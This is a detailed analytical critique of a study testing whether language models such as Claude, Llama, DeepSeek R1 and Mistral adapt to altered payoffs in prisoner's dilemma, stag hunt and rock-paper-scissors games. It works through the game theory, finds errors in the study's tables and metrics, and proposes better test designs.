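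Yang and colleagues also tested remedies. On four of the datasets, giving models specialised tools for picking out the variables raised their final scores by only 1.2 to 4.2 points, while prompting them to reason through the unstated steps raised the scores by 3.3 to 11.2 points. Tools helped far less here than code had helped GPT-4 with alphabets, presumably because these tools didn't perform the step the models were getting wrong. The study doesn't compare the final stage with an equally long calculation under default conditions, so it can't show whether habit causes the failures it locates.

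### Newer models

GPT-4's scores from 2023 are out of date, and later studies have used different tasks and scoring, so it is hard to measure how far the gap has closed. GPT-5's score of 82.7 on number-base problems suggests a large improvement on GPT-4's 38.6 per cent in base 9, but the two figures are not on the same scale.

Small models still do worse when a familiar task is altered. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports results for two models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and earns rewards for good answers. When the problems stated rules that contradict known facts, accuracy fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2 to 36.0 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter model. The models' written working suggested that they were reciting what they knew instead of applying the new rule, which points to habit more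 than difficulty as the cause.

The question remains unsettled for letter strings. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) still describes the evidence as conflicting on whether models can transfer analogies to new domains.

Extra reasoning seems to narrow the gap. *CTE-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict the behaviour of software whose rules have been altered. It includes a small trial with DeepSeek V4-Flash. On the 37 steps where the alteration made a difference, the model got 20 right (54.1 per cent) with reasoning switched off and 29 right (78.4 per cent) with it on. This result comes from one model and a few dozen steps, but it fits what Lekeas and Stamatopoulos saw in the prisoner's dilemma, where Llama-3-70B stopped cooperating by default once it could work through the problem before answering.

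## Turning a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt: the design and its predictions

Changing a game's payoffs adds much less difficulty than changing the number base of an addition problem. The prompts for a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt can be identical except for the numbers, but the two games should be played differently.

Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, gives an everyday example of how a small change can turn one game into another. Two men are in a rowboat, one behind the other, each with a pair of oars, and a hot dinner is waiting across the lake. Each man prefers to row whether or not the other does, because rowing gets them home sooner. Skyrms calls this game Prisoner's Delight, and cooperation in it is easy. If the men instead sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone only turns the boat in circles. Neither then has a reason to row unless the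 other does, which makes the game a stag hunt.

### Four versions of one game

Georgousis and colleagues made this kind of change by swapping two payoffs. They also tried renaming the actions, which gives four versions of the game.

| Version | Action names | R | T | P | S | Each player's total if both cooperate for 16 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prisoner's dilemma | C, D | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 64 |
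| Label change | Stag, Hare | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 64 |
| Payoff change | C, D | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 96 |
| Joint change | Stag, Hare | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 96 |

Changing both the names and the payoffs produces the textbook stag hunt with its usual names, as the researchers note. The unfamiliar versions are the two that change only one, because they combine the names from one famous game with the payoffs from another.

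Those two versions are also the most useful for detecting memorised play. Suppose a model has learned to defect in games with C and D and to hunt the stag in games with stags and hares. If it ignores the payoffs, it will defect after the payoff change and hunt the stag after the label change. A player who wants points, treats each round as a separate game and expects its partner to cooperate will cooperate after the payoff change and hunt the hare after the label change. In the original game and the joint version, the model and this player make the same moves.

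### Models, prompts and partners

The researchers tested six models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and Mistral Large. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 both with and without extended thinking, for eight set-ups in all. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind current ones.

In each set-up, the researchers prompted the model in three styles. They asked only for a move, asked it to think step by step, or asked it to consider several strategies and perspectives before choosing. They also combined each style with majority voting, in which the model answers several times and the most common move counts. They capped replies at 50 tokens (word fragments), or about 40 English words, which leaves little room for the analysis requested in two of the three styles. A weak effect of prompting here would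 therefore be little evidence about the value of reasoning.

The prompt included an instruction to maximise points and a tip to pay attention to the payoff matrix. This makes the test fairer in one respect, because it specifies the goal and directs the model to the numbers. But the prompt doesn't specify what the model should believe about its partner.

Each model played against copies of itself and against four programmed players. One followed a single-round equilibrium, which in the prisoner's dilemma means always defecting. Another alternated between defecting and cooperating. The other two, including tit-for-tat, responded to the model's moves.

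The researchers played each match five times, or twice when they used majority voting. Two matches are very few in a game with two stable outcomes. In the stag hunt, a pair that cooperates throughout one match and defects throughout the other scores 96 and 32 points, for an average of 64. That average describes neither match, and it equals the score for full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

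### One round at a time

If the partner cooperates with probability q, a single round has these average payoffs:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q | 6q + (1 − q) = 1 + 5q |
| Defect | 6q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 4q | 4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 2q |
| Cooperating minus defecting | −1 − q | 3q − 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference is negative for every q because defecting is dominant. In the stag hunt, it is positive when q exceeds one third, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff if the partner is even moderately likely to cooperate.

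If a player cooperates with probability p and its opponent cooperates with probability q, the player's average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma is 2 − p + 4q − pq. Georgousis and colleagues print 2 + p + 4q − 3pq, which would give a lone cooperator 3 points instead of 1. This is an algebra error, and the payoff matrix above it in the paper and the formula for the stag hunt are both correct.

### Stag is the better bet here

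Game theorists have more than one way of choosing between mutual stag and mutual hare. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is the one that pays both players more. In a stag hunt, this is always mutual stag. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is the best reply to a partner who is equally likely to pick either action. It is a natural choice for a player who has no idea what the partner will do.

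Mutual stag is the risk-dominant equilibrium under these payoffs, although Georgousis and colleagues give that label to mutual hare, as descriptions of the stag hunt usually do. Against a partner who is equally likely to do either, hunting stag earns an average of 3.5 points and hunting hare earns 3. The threshold of one third leads to the same conclusion, since one half is above it. Hare is safer only in that its worst outcome is 2 points, compared with 1 for stag.

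Continuing to defect in this stag hunt is justified only if the model puts the chance of its partner cooperating below one third, or gives most weight to the worst case. Cooperation is less impressive here than it would be in a riskier hunt, because payoff dominance and risk dominance both favour stag.

The threshold for any stag hunt is (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)]. P − S is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector, and R − T is what a player loses by defecting on a cooperator. Hare is risk-dominant when the first loss is larger than the second. With R = 6, T = 5, P = 3 and S = 0, the losses are 3 and 1, so the threshold is three quarters. Against a partner who is equally likely to do either, stag now earns 3 on average and hare earns 4. Hare is also risk-dominant in Affonso's stag hunt, which has a threshold of two thirds.

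Running both stag hunts would be more informative than running either alone. A player that thinks its partner is as likely to cooperate as not should hunt stag when the threshold is one third and hare when it is three quarters. A model that cooperates by default would hunt stag both times. The comparison works best in single rounds, because repeated play gives players another reason to cooperate.

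### What repetition changes

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, the first experiment, in early 1950, already used repeated play: the experimenters had two colleagues play a game with the dilemma's payoff structure 100 times in a row. How long a match has to be for cooperation to be the better choice depends on how the partner punishes defection.

The simplest case is a partner who never forgives a defection. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, describes the Grim Strategy, in which a player cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever. Suppose the match continues after each round with probability δ. Against a Grim partner in the prisoner's dilemma, a player who always cooperates earns 4 points a round, for an average total of 4/(1 − δ). A player who always defects earns 6 points in the first round and 2 in each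 later round, for an average total of 6 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ gives 4 for cooperating and 6 − 4δ for defecting, so cooperating is at least as good when δ is one half or more.

In the four-letter notation, the condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The numerator is the immediate gain from defecting, and a larger gap between T and P makes the punishment harsher relative to that gain. The condition is easy to meet here, since a match with δ = 1/2 lasts only two rounds on average.

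Tit-for-tat is a milder threat, so it sustains cooperation only if the game is expected to last somewhat longer. A player can defect once, accept one round of retaliation and then return to mutual cooperation. This earns 6 and then 1, while steady cooperation earns 4 in both rounds. Because the second round happens only with probability δ, cooperating is at least as good when 4 + 4δ ≥ 6 + δ, which means δ must be at least two thirds, or an average game length of at least three rounds.

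A 16-round match is far longer than either condition requires. The table shows a player's total payoff over 16 rounds of the original prisoner's dilemma if each player can only follow the Grim Strategy or defect in every round.

| Your strategy | Partner plays Grim | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim | 64 | 31 |
| Always defect | 36 | 32 |

These totals have the structure of a stag hunt because Grim is the best reply to Grim, and defecting is the best reply to a partner who always defects. If the partner plays Grim with probability x, Grim has the higher average total when x exceeds 1/29, or about 3.4 per cent. Repetition alone therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and this stag hunt is much less risky than the one the researchers created by exchanging R and T.

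The argument depends on the players not knowing that round 16 is the last. If they knew, backward induction would lead them to defect from the start, although people do not always follow this reasoning. *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games*, another textbook chapter, notes that people cooperate more when they are unsure how inclined the other player is to cooperate.

Georgousis and colleagues don't mention the number 16 in their game description or in the three prompt templates they print. All three templates include the words "You are playing a repeated game", so a model that followed its instructions could reasonably play as if more rounds were coming.

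### Predictions for two copies of a model

The table shows what four kinds of player would do in a match against a copy of themselves, and each copy's total points after 16 rounds. Both payoff-followers play to earn points. The one-shot payoff-follower treats every round as a separate game, while the repeated-game payoff-follower expects the match to continue and its partner to return cooperation.

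| Player | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Cooperates, 64 | Cooperates, 96 |
| Always defects | Defects, 32 | Defects, 32 |
| One-shot payoff-follower | Defects, 32 | Cooperates if q is above 1/3, 96; defects if q is below 1/3, 32 |
| Repeated-game payoff-follower | Cooperates, 64 | Cooperates, 96 |

A player that always cooperates and one that follows repeated-game payoffs are predicted to behave identically, so no number of extra matches between copies could tell them apart. Only a player that follows one-shot payoffs and trusts its partner enough changes its behaviour when the payoffs change.

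Georgousis and colleagues intended the test to catch a different default, defection. They reasoned that a model that keeps defecting in the stag hunt is probably relying on the standard prisoner's dilemma, while a move towards mutual stag indicates sensitivity to the new payoffs. This works for a model that begins by defecting and then switches, but not for one that already cooperates in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, because it can't become any more cooperative.

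Continued defection is also ambiguous, because a model that always defects and a model that follows the payoffs but distrusts its partner will both hunt hare. If both copies defect in the first round, each has some evidence that its partner is a defector, so defecting again may be a best reply. Both can then keep hunting hare even though they have read the payoffs correctly. First-round moves are therefore easier to interpret than totals, but they still depend on what each model expected before the match began.

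### A third game

To separate a cooperative habit from repeated-game reasoning, an experimenter needs a game in which cooperation has no advantage even over many rounds. Exchanging R and P in the original prisoner's dilemma gives such a game, with R = 2, P = 4, T = 6 and S = 1.

| Your action | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| Defect | 6 | 4 |

Defecting is still dominant. The expected payoff from cooperating minus that from defecting is now −3 − q, so the incentive to defect in a single round is stronger than before. The dilemma has disappeared, because mutual defection earns each player 4 points and mutual cooperation only 2.

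Repeating the game doesn't restore a reason to cooperate. A player who always defects gets at least 4 points a round whatever the partner does, so no threat could make it accept 2. Taking turns at exploiting each other doesn't help either, since alternating between 6 and 1 averages 3.5. Even a player who wants the largest combined score should defect.

Two players that always cooperate would finish this game with 32 points each, while two that follow the repeated-game payoffs would finish with 64 each. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, the two kinds of player earned the same as each other. The experimenter has to keep the names C and D, because the test is whether a model still picks the action it associates with cooperation when that action has become a poor choice for everyone.

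Skyrms's Prisoner's Delight can test models that always defect, which the third game can't do because defecting is correct in it. Its payoffs, R = 6, S = 2, T = 4 and P = 1, swap what the original prisoner's dilemma gave players for cooperating and for defecting. Cooperating now earns 1 + q more than defecting, where q is the probability that the partner cooperates, so it is the better choice whatever the partner does. Even a distrustful player who wants points should therefore cooperate, and a model can't justify defecting by fear of its partner. Two models that always defect would finish with 16 points each, while mutual cooperation would have earned them 96 each.

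A model could pass all of these tests with a crude rule that ignores T and S. It would compare R with P and pick the action that pays more when both players choose it. This rule leads it to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and Prisoner's Delight, and to defect in the third game, just as a model that follows the payoffs in a repeated game would. Matches between copies are a poor way to detect the rule, because two copies that follow it always make the same move and so never receive T or S.

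### Partners that don't adapt

The alternating partner in the existing design can reveal it. This partner cooperates in eight of the 16 rounds and defects in the other eight, whatever the model does. The table shows the totals that different strategies would earn against this partner.

| Strategy against the alternating partner | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 40 | 56 |
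| Always defect | 64 | 48 |
| Copy the partner's previous move | 54 or 56 | 40 or 42 |
| Best reply in every round | 64 | 64 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who wants points should defect throughout once it sees that its moves don't affect the partner. In the stag hunt, it should match the partner's next move, which alternates between cooperating and defecting. Copying the partner's previous move produces a mismatch in every round after the first, so a memorised tit-for-tat does worse in the stag hunt than either constant strategy. The totals for copying depend on the partner's first move. A player using only R and P to choose its moves cooperates in every round of both games, earning 40 points in the prisoner's dilemma and 56 in the stag hunt.

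A real model would fall slightly short of 64 even if it followed the payoffs, because it needs a few rounds to discover the pattern. Its moves after that point are better evidence than its total, because they would show whether it had used the payoffs to decide how to respond to a predictable partner, which is harder than reading the matrix.

The programmed equilibrium player is much less useful in the stag hunt. The models averaged between 36 and 49 points against it, but could have earned at most 32 against a constant defector, so it evidently does not always defect. Their scores fit the game's mixed equilibrium, in which each player cooperates one third of the time. Against a partner that cooperates that often, cooperating and defecting both earn an average of 2⅔ points a round. Every strategy then has the same expected total of about 42.7 points, so scores against this player cannot distinguish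 a model that calculates its best move from one that always makes the same move.

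## Turning a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt: what the models did

Georgousis and colleagues concluded that the strongest models had adapted to the new payoffs. In their view, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 switched from defection, which the prisoner's dilemma rewards, to mutual cooperation in the stag hunt, while Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 remained cautious and Mistral Large was unstable. They saw the repeated scores of 96 as a sign of "genuine sensitivity to altered incentives". Their tables suggest, though, that Claude Sonnet 4 responded most to the payoffs.

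### Matches between copies

The table gives each model's average points when both copies received the plain prompt, which asked only for a move. The number after ± is the standard deviation over five matches.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0 ± 0.0 | 96.0 ± 0.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.0 ± 0.0 | 96.0 ± 0.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 64.0 ± 0.0 | 96.0 ± 0.0 |
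| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 ± 0.0 | 96.0 ± 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4 ± 15.5 | 84.4 ± 25.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 32.0 ± 0.0 | 68.0 ± 32.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.8 ± 4.1 | 43.8 ± 22.0 |
| Mistral Large | 61.4 ± 3.2 | 66.2 ± 20.0 |

The models in the first four rows already cooperated in every round of the original game, under all 72 combinations of prompts that the researchers tried. In the stag hunt, they scored 96 in 71 of the 72 combinations. The exception was a pairing of two Llama copies that averaged 86.8, which is consistent with four matches at 96 points and one at 50.

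Because of a ceiling effect, these models had no room to become more cooperative. A cooperative habit and sensible repeated play are both predicted to raise the score from 64 points to 96, so the scores can't be used to tell them apart.

Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking did change its play. With the plain prompt, its copies defected against each other in all 16 rounds of all five prisoner's dilemmas, but cooperated about 60 per cent of the time in the stag hunt. Their stag hunt scores averaged 68 with a spread of 32.6 points, which is about what three matches near 92 and two near 32 would produce. Most pairs therefore seem to have found the better equilibrium, while the others settled on hare.

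This spread is to be expected in a game with two stable outcomes, since each copy has to guess what the other will do, though the researchers count it against the model. Of the four kinds of player in the earlier predictions, only the one that treats each round separately and trusts its partner enough should switch from defecting to cooperating. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking comes closest to that player. Its play also lowered its payoff, since two copies that defect throughout the prisoner's dilemma earn half of what two cooperators earn.

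The prompt affected Claude Sonnet 4 as well. Without extended thinking, it cooperated in roughly 70 per cent of stag hunt rounds when asked only for a move and 30 per cent when asked to think step by step. Thinking step by step could make a player more aware that its partner might defect. However, each figure comes from 15 matches, and one bad opening can decide a whole match.

### Opponents that changed with the game

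Matches against programmed players could have avoided the ceiling problem, because the models did not cooperate fully with them in the prisoner's dilemma. For example, against the player that reacts to the model's most frequent move, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in 10 to 20 per cent of rounds in the prisoner's dilemma and 90 to 100 per cent in the stag hunt. But the opponent also changed between the two games, so the payoffs may not explain the whole increase.

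Three of the four programmed players use the payoffs to choose their moves. The equilibrium player seems to go from always defecting in the prisoner's dilemma to cooperating about a third of the time in the stag hunt. The frequency player chooses the best reply to the model's most common move. That reply is always to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the stag hunt it is to cooperate with a model that mostly cooperates.

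The third is the player the researchers call tit-for-tat, which seems to make the best reply to the model's latest move instead of copying it. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged only 30 to 32 points against this player, no more than mutual defection would have earned. Such a low score would be very unlikely against an opponent that returned cooperative moves. In the stag hunt, the best reply to either move is the same move, so the player behaves like an ordinary tit-for-tat.

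A model could therefore appear to adapt by following a rule that ignores the payoffs. Suppose a model has memorised ordinary tit-for-tat and plays against the frequency player, whose first move seems to be random. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model soon defects because its opponent always defects after the first round, and it finishes with 31 or 33 points. In the stag hunt, it scores 96 if the opponent opens by cooperating. If the opponent opens by defecting, the model earns 1 point in the first round, earns 4 by retaliating in the second, and then cooperates for the remaining 14, finishing with 89.

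Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears to have earned those scores. Its averages against the frequency player in the stag hunt were 89.0, 92.5 and 93.2, and each could come from games that all scored either 89 or 96. A game totals 89 only if it has 14 rounds of mutual cooperation, one in which the model cooperates and its opponent defects, and one in which the reverse happens. Because the model may have been following tit-for-tat, the rise in cooperation is weak evidence that it attended to the payoffs. The scores don't prove that it was following tit-for-tat, since a player trying to earn points would also cooperate with this opponent.

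Bad openings against the tit-for-tat player are more revealing. With the plain prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 59.2 points against it in the stag hunt, with a standard deviation of 33.6. Two matches at 96 and three at about 35 would give those figures. A score of 35 means the match soon fell into mutual defection. If the model had kept cooperating after a bad opening, the opponent would have copied it from the second round on, and the model would have earned 91. A good repeated-game player should have spotted this, with up to 15 rounds left to repair the damage.

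A model can score 96 only if both players cooperate in every round, and the opponent then earns 96 as well. Georgousis and colleagues nevertheless interpret the high scores against these two opponents as exploitation.

### The opponent that stayed the same

Only the alternating player made the same moves in both games. The totals for constant defection confirm that it cooperated in half the rounds. Under several prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking defected in every round of the prisoner's dilemma and earned exactly 64 points, which is 6 points for each of the eight rounds in which the alternating player cooperated and 2 for each of the eight in which it defected.

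In the stag hunt, a player who made the best reply to every move would earn 64 points. Always cooperating would earn 56, and always defecting would earn 48. A player who defected for four rounds while learning the pattern and then predicted every move correctly would earn 60. A player who chose by coin toss each round would average 52.

The models did poorly by any of these standards. Across the eight set-ups and six prompt styles, their stag hunt averages ranged from 40.0 to 58.0. Only two of the 48 averages beat constant cooperation, and 35 were below the 52 that a coin-tosser would average. A coin-tosser would also average 52 in the prisoner's dilemma, but none of the models' averages in that game were lower.

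A model's scores in the two games can also show whether its play changed. Against this opponent, constant defection scores 64 points in the prisoner's dilemma. Each time a player cooperates instead, it loses 2 points if the opponent cooperates and 1 if the opponent defects. In the stag hunt, constant defection scores 48, and each time the player cooperates instead, it gains 2 points if the opponent cooperates and loses 1 if the opponent defects.

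With the plain prompt and majority voting, Llama 3.3 scored 52 in both games and cooperated in half the rounds of each. Its eight cooperative moves lost it 12 points in the prisoner's dilemma and gained it 4 in the stag hunt, so in each game they must have met four cooperative moves and four defections. Llama's choices had therefore not shifted in the direction that the payoffs favoured. The same prompt without voting gave similar averages, 52.0 and 51.4 over five matches of each game, so the result was not limited to the two voted matches.

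Mistral Large is an even clearer case. With voting and the prompt that asks for several perspectives, it scored 56 in the prisoner's dilemma and 40 in the stag hunt, cooperating in half the rounds each time. A player who starts by cooperating and then copies the alternating opponent's previous move would get exactly the same totals. In both games Mistral cooperated only when the opponent was defecting, which loses few points in the prisoner's dilemma but is the worst possible timing in the stag hunt.

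DeepSeek R1 kept defecting, which is the experiment's best evidence for a default of defection. It cooperated in at most a fifth of rounds under any prompt in either game, and its stag hunt averages were all between 47.8 and 49.0, close to the 48 points for constant defection. Expecting the other player to defect is a much weaker explanation here than it would be against a copy of itself, because after a few rounds the history showed that the opponent cooperated half the time, and cooperating earns more points on average whenever the opponent's chance of cooperating is above one third. DeepSeek might have been guarding against the worst case, scoring 1 instead of 2 when the opponent defects, but its instructions were to maximise points.

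Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking had the highest average, 58.0, using the plain prompt and voting. Its two matches with this setup apparently ended on 55 and 61 points. In the 61-point match, it cooperated in seven of the opponent's eight cooperative rounds and only one of the others, which is close to how a player who had learned the pattern would play. It did not do this reliably, and its other five averages were between 48.0 and 50.2.

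### Tables under the wrong headings

The tables for the two games with actions named Stag and Hare can't be right as labelled in the paper's first version, from March 2026. The table for the game that changed only the names and kept the prisoner's dilemma payoffs shows copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet earning 96 points each while cooperating in every round, but full cooperation under those payoffs earns only 64. The table for the game that changed both names and payoffs shows 64 points for full cooperation, although the stag hunt payoffs would give 96.

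The two sets of results therefore appear to be swapped. The swap affects the tables for points, cooperation and how quickly models understood their opponents, and apparently the efficiency table too.

The table headed as the label change contains matches that used stag hunt payoffs, which undermines one of the paper's main claims, that new names alone can slow a model's adaptation. In that table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the plain prompt took until round 14 on average to "comprehend" the equilibrium player, compared with round 2.2 in the original game. The matches that changed only the names are in the other table, and there it took until round 1.8. Against the alternating player, its average fell from 8.4 in the original game to 2.0 with new names, so new names did not slow this model at all. Llama did become slower against the equilibrium player, going from 2.8 to 6.4.

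Correcting the headings changes two more conclusions. The matches reported as changing both names and payoffs resembled the original prisoner's dilemma because they had its payoffs. Georgousis and colleagues described the resemblance as if the models had failed to carry over what they did in the stag hunt. Claude Sonnet 4, whose scores in these matches stayed in the 30s and 40s, was defecting in a game where defection is dominant, but the researchers took those scores to mean that the combined change had made it more brittle.

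It is not entirely certain which names belong to which of the two sets of stag hunt results. When discussing efficiency, the researchers call the column headed as the label change "pd-alt" and the column headed as the payoff change "sh". If "pd-alt" means the prisoner's dilemma with altered payoffs and "sh" means the stag hunt with its usual names, all three altered versions are under the wrong headings.

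Mistral's results favour that reading. With the original payoffs, it cooperated with copies of itself in 91 per cent of rounds when the actions were called C and D and 61 per cent when they were called Stag and Hare. In the two sets of stag hunt results, the rates are 95 and 64 per cent. If "pd-alt" used C and D, Mistral cooperated more than 90 per cent of the time with those names and a little over 60 per cent with Stag and Hare, whatever the payoffs were. If the tables were only swapped in pairs, it cooperated most when the names and payoffs came from the same game. On either reading, changing the names while keeping the payoffs changed Mistral's cooperation rate by about 30 percentage points, which still supports the paper's claim that it is sensitive to labels.

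Averaging over the two sets of names avoids the problem, because it no longer matters which stag hunt results used which names. The table shows these averages for matches between copies and for matches against the alternating player, with every prompt style weighted equally. The figures could be a few points off because the published rates have only one decimal place.

| Model | Cooperation with copies, dilemma payoffs | With copies, stag hunt payoffs | Cooperation with the alternating player, dilemma payoffs | With the alternating player, stag hunt payoffs |
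|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 28% | 33% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 97% | 100% | 30% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 98% | 100% | 33% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 45% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14% | 58% | 16% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 9% | 71% | 8% | 30% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5% | 14% | 5% | 13% |
| Mistral Large | 76% | 80% | 44% | 49% |

Against a player that alternates between cooperating and defecting, someone who wanted points and could predict its moves would never cooperate under the dilemma payoffs and would cooperate in half the rounds under the stag hunt payoffs. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking shifted the most in that direction, with its cooperation rate rising by 22 percentage points. It also had the largest shift when playing copies of itself, 62 percentage points, which a fixed habit of cooperating or defecting can't explain.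 Against the alternating player, Llama cooperated slightly less under the stag hunt payoffs than under the dilemma payoffs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate barely changed.

Even Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking responded only partly to the changed payoffs. Its scores against the alternating player imply that it cooperated about as often when the opponent defected as when the opponent cooperated. Its choices seem to reflect that cooperation had become more worthwhile, but not when it was worthwhile.

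Georgousis and colleagues have since released a second version of the paper. Its abstract repeats the original conclusions and mentions no correction to the tables.

### A score that rewards constant defection

Georgousis and colleagues also report a score for "opponent comprehension", meant to show how soon a model understood the other player. The score is the earliest round from which the model earns at least as much as its opponent in 90 per cent of the remaining rounds. A score of 1 is perfect, and 17 means the model never reached this standard in a 16-round match.

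A player who always defects gets a perfect score of 1 against every opponent without understanding either game, because it never earns less than its opponent in any round. In the prisoner's dilemma, it earns 6 points to a cooperator's 1 and ties with a defector at 2 each. In the stag hunt, it earns 4 to a cooperator's 1 and again ties with a defector.

This measure can be misleading. Against the alternating player in the stag hunt, constant cooperation earns 56 points, 8 more than constant defection. But the cooperator earns less than its opponent in every round where the opponent defects. By the definition, it therefore doesn't comprehend the opponent until round 16, the last, when the opponent cooperates, so it scores 16. Constant defection gets the best score despite earning fewer points, because the measure compares the model's payoff with the opponent's, while the instructions were to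 maximise the model's own.

It has a similar flaw in matches between copies. Two models that cooperate from the first round always tie, so both immediately score 1. The researchers describe this as an early inference of cooperative intent, but two programs that couldn't read the history would get the same score.

The published stag hunt scores don't follow this definition consistently. With voting and the prompt that asks for several perspectives, DeepSeek R1 never cooperated with the alternating player, which should have given it a score of 1, but the table lists 17. Late comprehension in the stag hunt is therefore poor evidence for the researchers' suggestion that models first chose the safe equilibrium and then switched. The moves in each round would show whether they did.

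### Small samples and reply length

Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated with itself every time, so five matches, or two with majority voting, are enough to establish that it does. That is too few to rank prompts in the stag hunt, where one match can end with a score near 96 and the next near 32. With majority voting, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking averaged 32.5 in one pairing and 94.0 in another that differed only in the partner's prompt.

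Invalid answers were too rare to matter. DeepSeek R1 gave valid moves 99.1 per cent of the time and Mistral Large 99.4 per cent, and the other models always gave valid moves.

The stated limit of 50 tokens per reply conflicts with the paper's efficiency figures. With the plain prompt, Llama averaged about 48 points a match in the original game and earned 25 points per thousand tokens. That works out to about 1,900 tokens a match, or 120 a round. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used more than 300 a round when asked to think step by step. Either the limit did not apply to whole replies or the count includes other text, so we can't tell from the experiment how much written reasoning a model needs to notice a payoff change.

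Efficiency, measured in points per thousand tokens, is also a poor way to compare the games, because the stag hunt awards more points for the same moves. Two copies of a model that cooperate throughout score 50 per cent more than they would in the prisoner's dilemma. This accounts for much of Llama's rise in efficiency from 25.0 to 40.9.

### Newer models and other defaults

In this experiment, the older Claude models cooperated with copies of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma, but the newest one mostly defected. Extended thinking alone doesn't explain the difference, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated fully in the original game with thinking on or off.

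Newer models don't all default to defection. In Affonso's games, the much later Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest cooperation rate of the 25 models and GPT-5 Nano the lowest. These rates aren't directly comparable with the ones here, but they show that recent models still have very different default strategies.

Turning a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt can therefore be informative for a model that defects, such as Claude Sonnet 4, because it has room to start cooperating. The change can be useless for a model that already cooperates, which has to be tested with a game like the third one described earlier, in which R and P change places.

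## Rock-paper-scissors with one outcome worth three times as much

In their second test, Georgousis and colleagues used rock-paper-scissors, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Neither player can benefit from cooperating, so a habit of cooperating can't hide a failure to read the payoffs, as it could in the prisoner's dilemma. The usual advice is to choose at random, playing each action a third of the time, but the researchers changed the payoffs so that this is no longer the equilibrium.

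### Four versions again

In the ordinary game, the winner gains 1 point, the loser loses 1, and a tie scores 0. The payoff change triples the points when Rock meets Paper, so Paper gains 3 and Rock loses 3. The label change swaps the names Rock and Paper, which reverses every rule: Rock beats Paper, Paper beats Scissors, and Scissors beats Rock. The joint change does both, so Rock gains 3 points against Paper.

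The models and prompt styles were the same as before, but each match lasted 24 rounds. The prompt gave each rule and its points in a sentence, and the model saw a history of its past moves and payoffs. Each model played against copies of itself and four programmed players. One played the equilibrium, one repeated a fixed pattern, one countered the model's most frequent move, and one countered its latest move.

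### Deriving the equilibrium

The table shows the average payoff from each action when the opponent plays Rock with probability r, Paper with probability p and Scissors with probability s.

| Your action | Ordinary game | Rock against Paper tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | s − p | s − 3p |
| Paper | r − s | 3r − s |
| Scissors | p − r | p − r |

In equilibrium, the opponent's mix must give all three of your actions the same average payoff. Otherwise you would favour one, and the opponent could exploit that. The two players are in identical positions and their payoffs add up to zero, so each action earns zero on average.

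For Scissors, this means r = p, and for Rock, it means s = 3p. The three probabilities add up to 1, so p + p + 3p = 1 and p is one fifth. Each player therefore plays Rock one fifth of the time, Paper one fifth and Scissors three fifths. The joint version has the same equilibrium because swapping the names Rock and Paper makes no difference when both have the same probability.

Tripling the stakes between Rock and Paper makes Scissors more common in equilibrium. The larger prize attracts players to Paper, and Scissors beats Paper, so Scissors must become common enough to offset that attraction. In general, each action's equilibrium share is proportional to the stakes between the other two. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) doubled the stakes between Rock and Scissors, which raises Paper's equilibrium share to one half and leaves one quarter each for Rock and Scissors.

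The first version of the paper by Georgousis and colleagues doesn't give numerical values for the equilibrium probabilities. It says only that the three are unequal, which is wrong because Rock and Paper have the same probability.

### Two directions to move

Georgousis and colleagues say that a shift towards "higher-reward actions" would show genuine adaptation to the new payoffs. Paper offers the highest reward, but its equilibrium share falls from one third to one fifth, as does that of rock, the other action with larger stakes. A model that worked out the equilibrium and played it would therefore choose both actions less often, which would count against it under this criterion.

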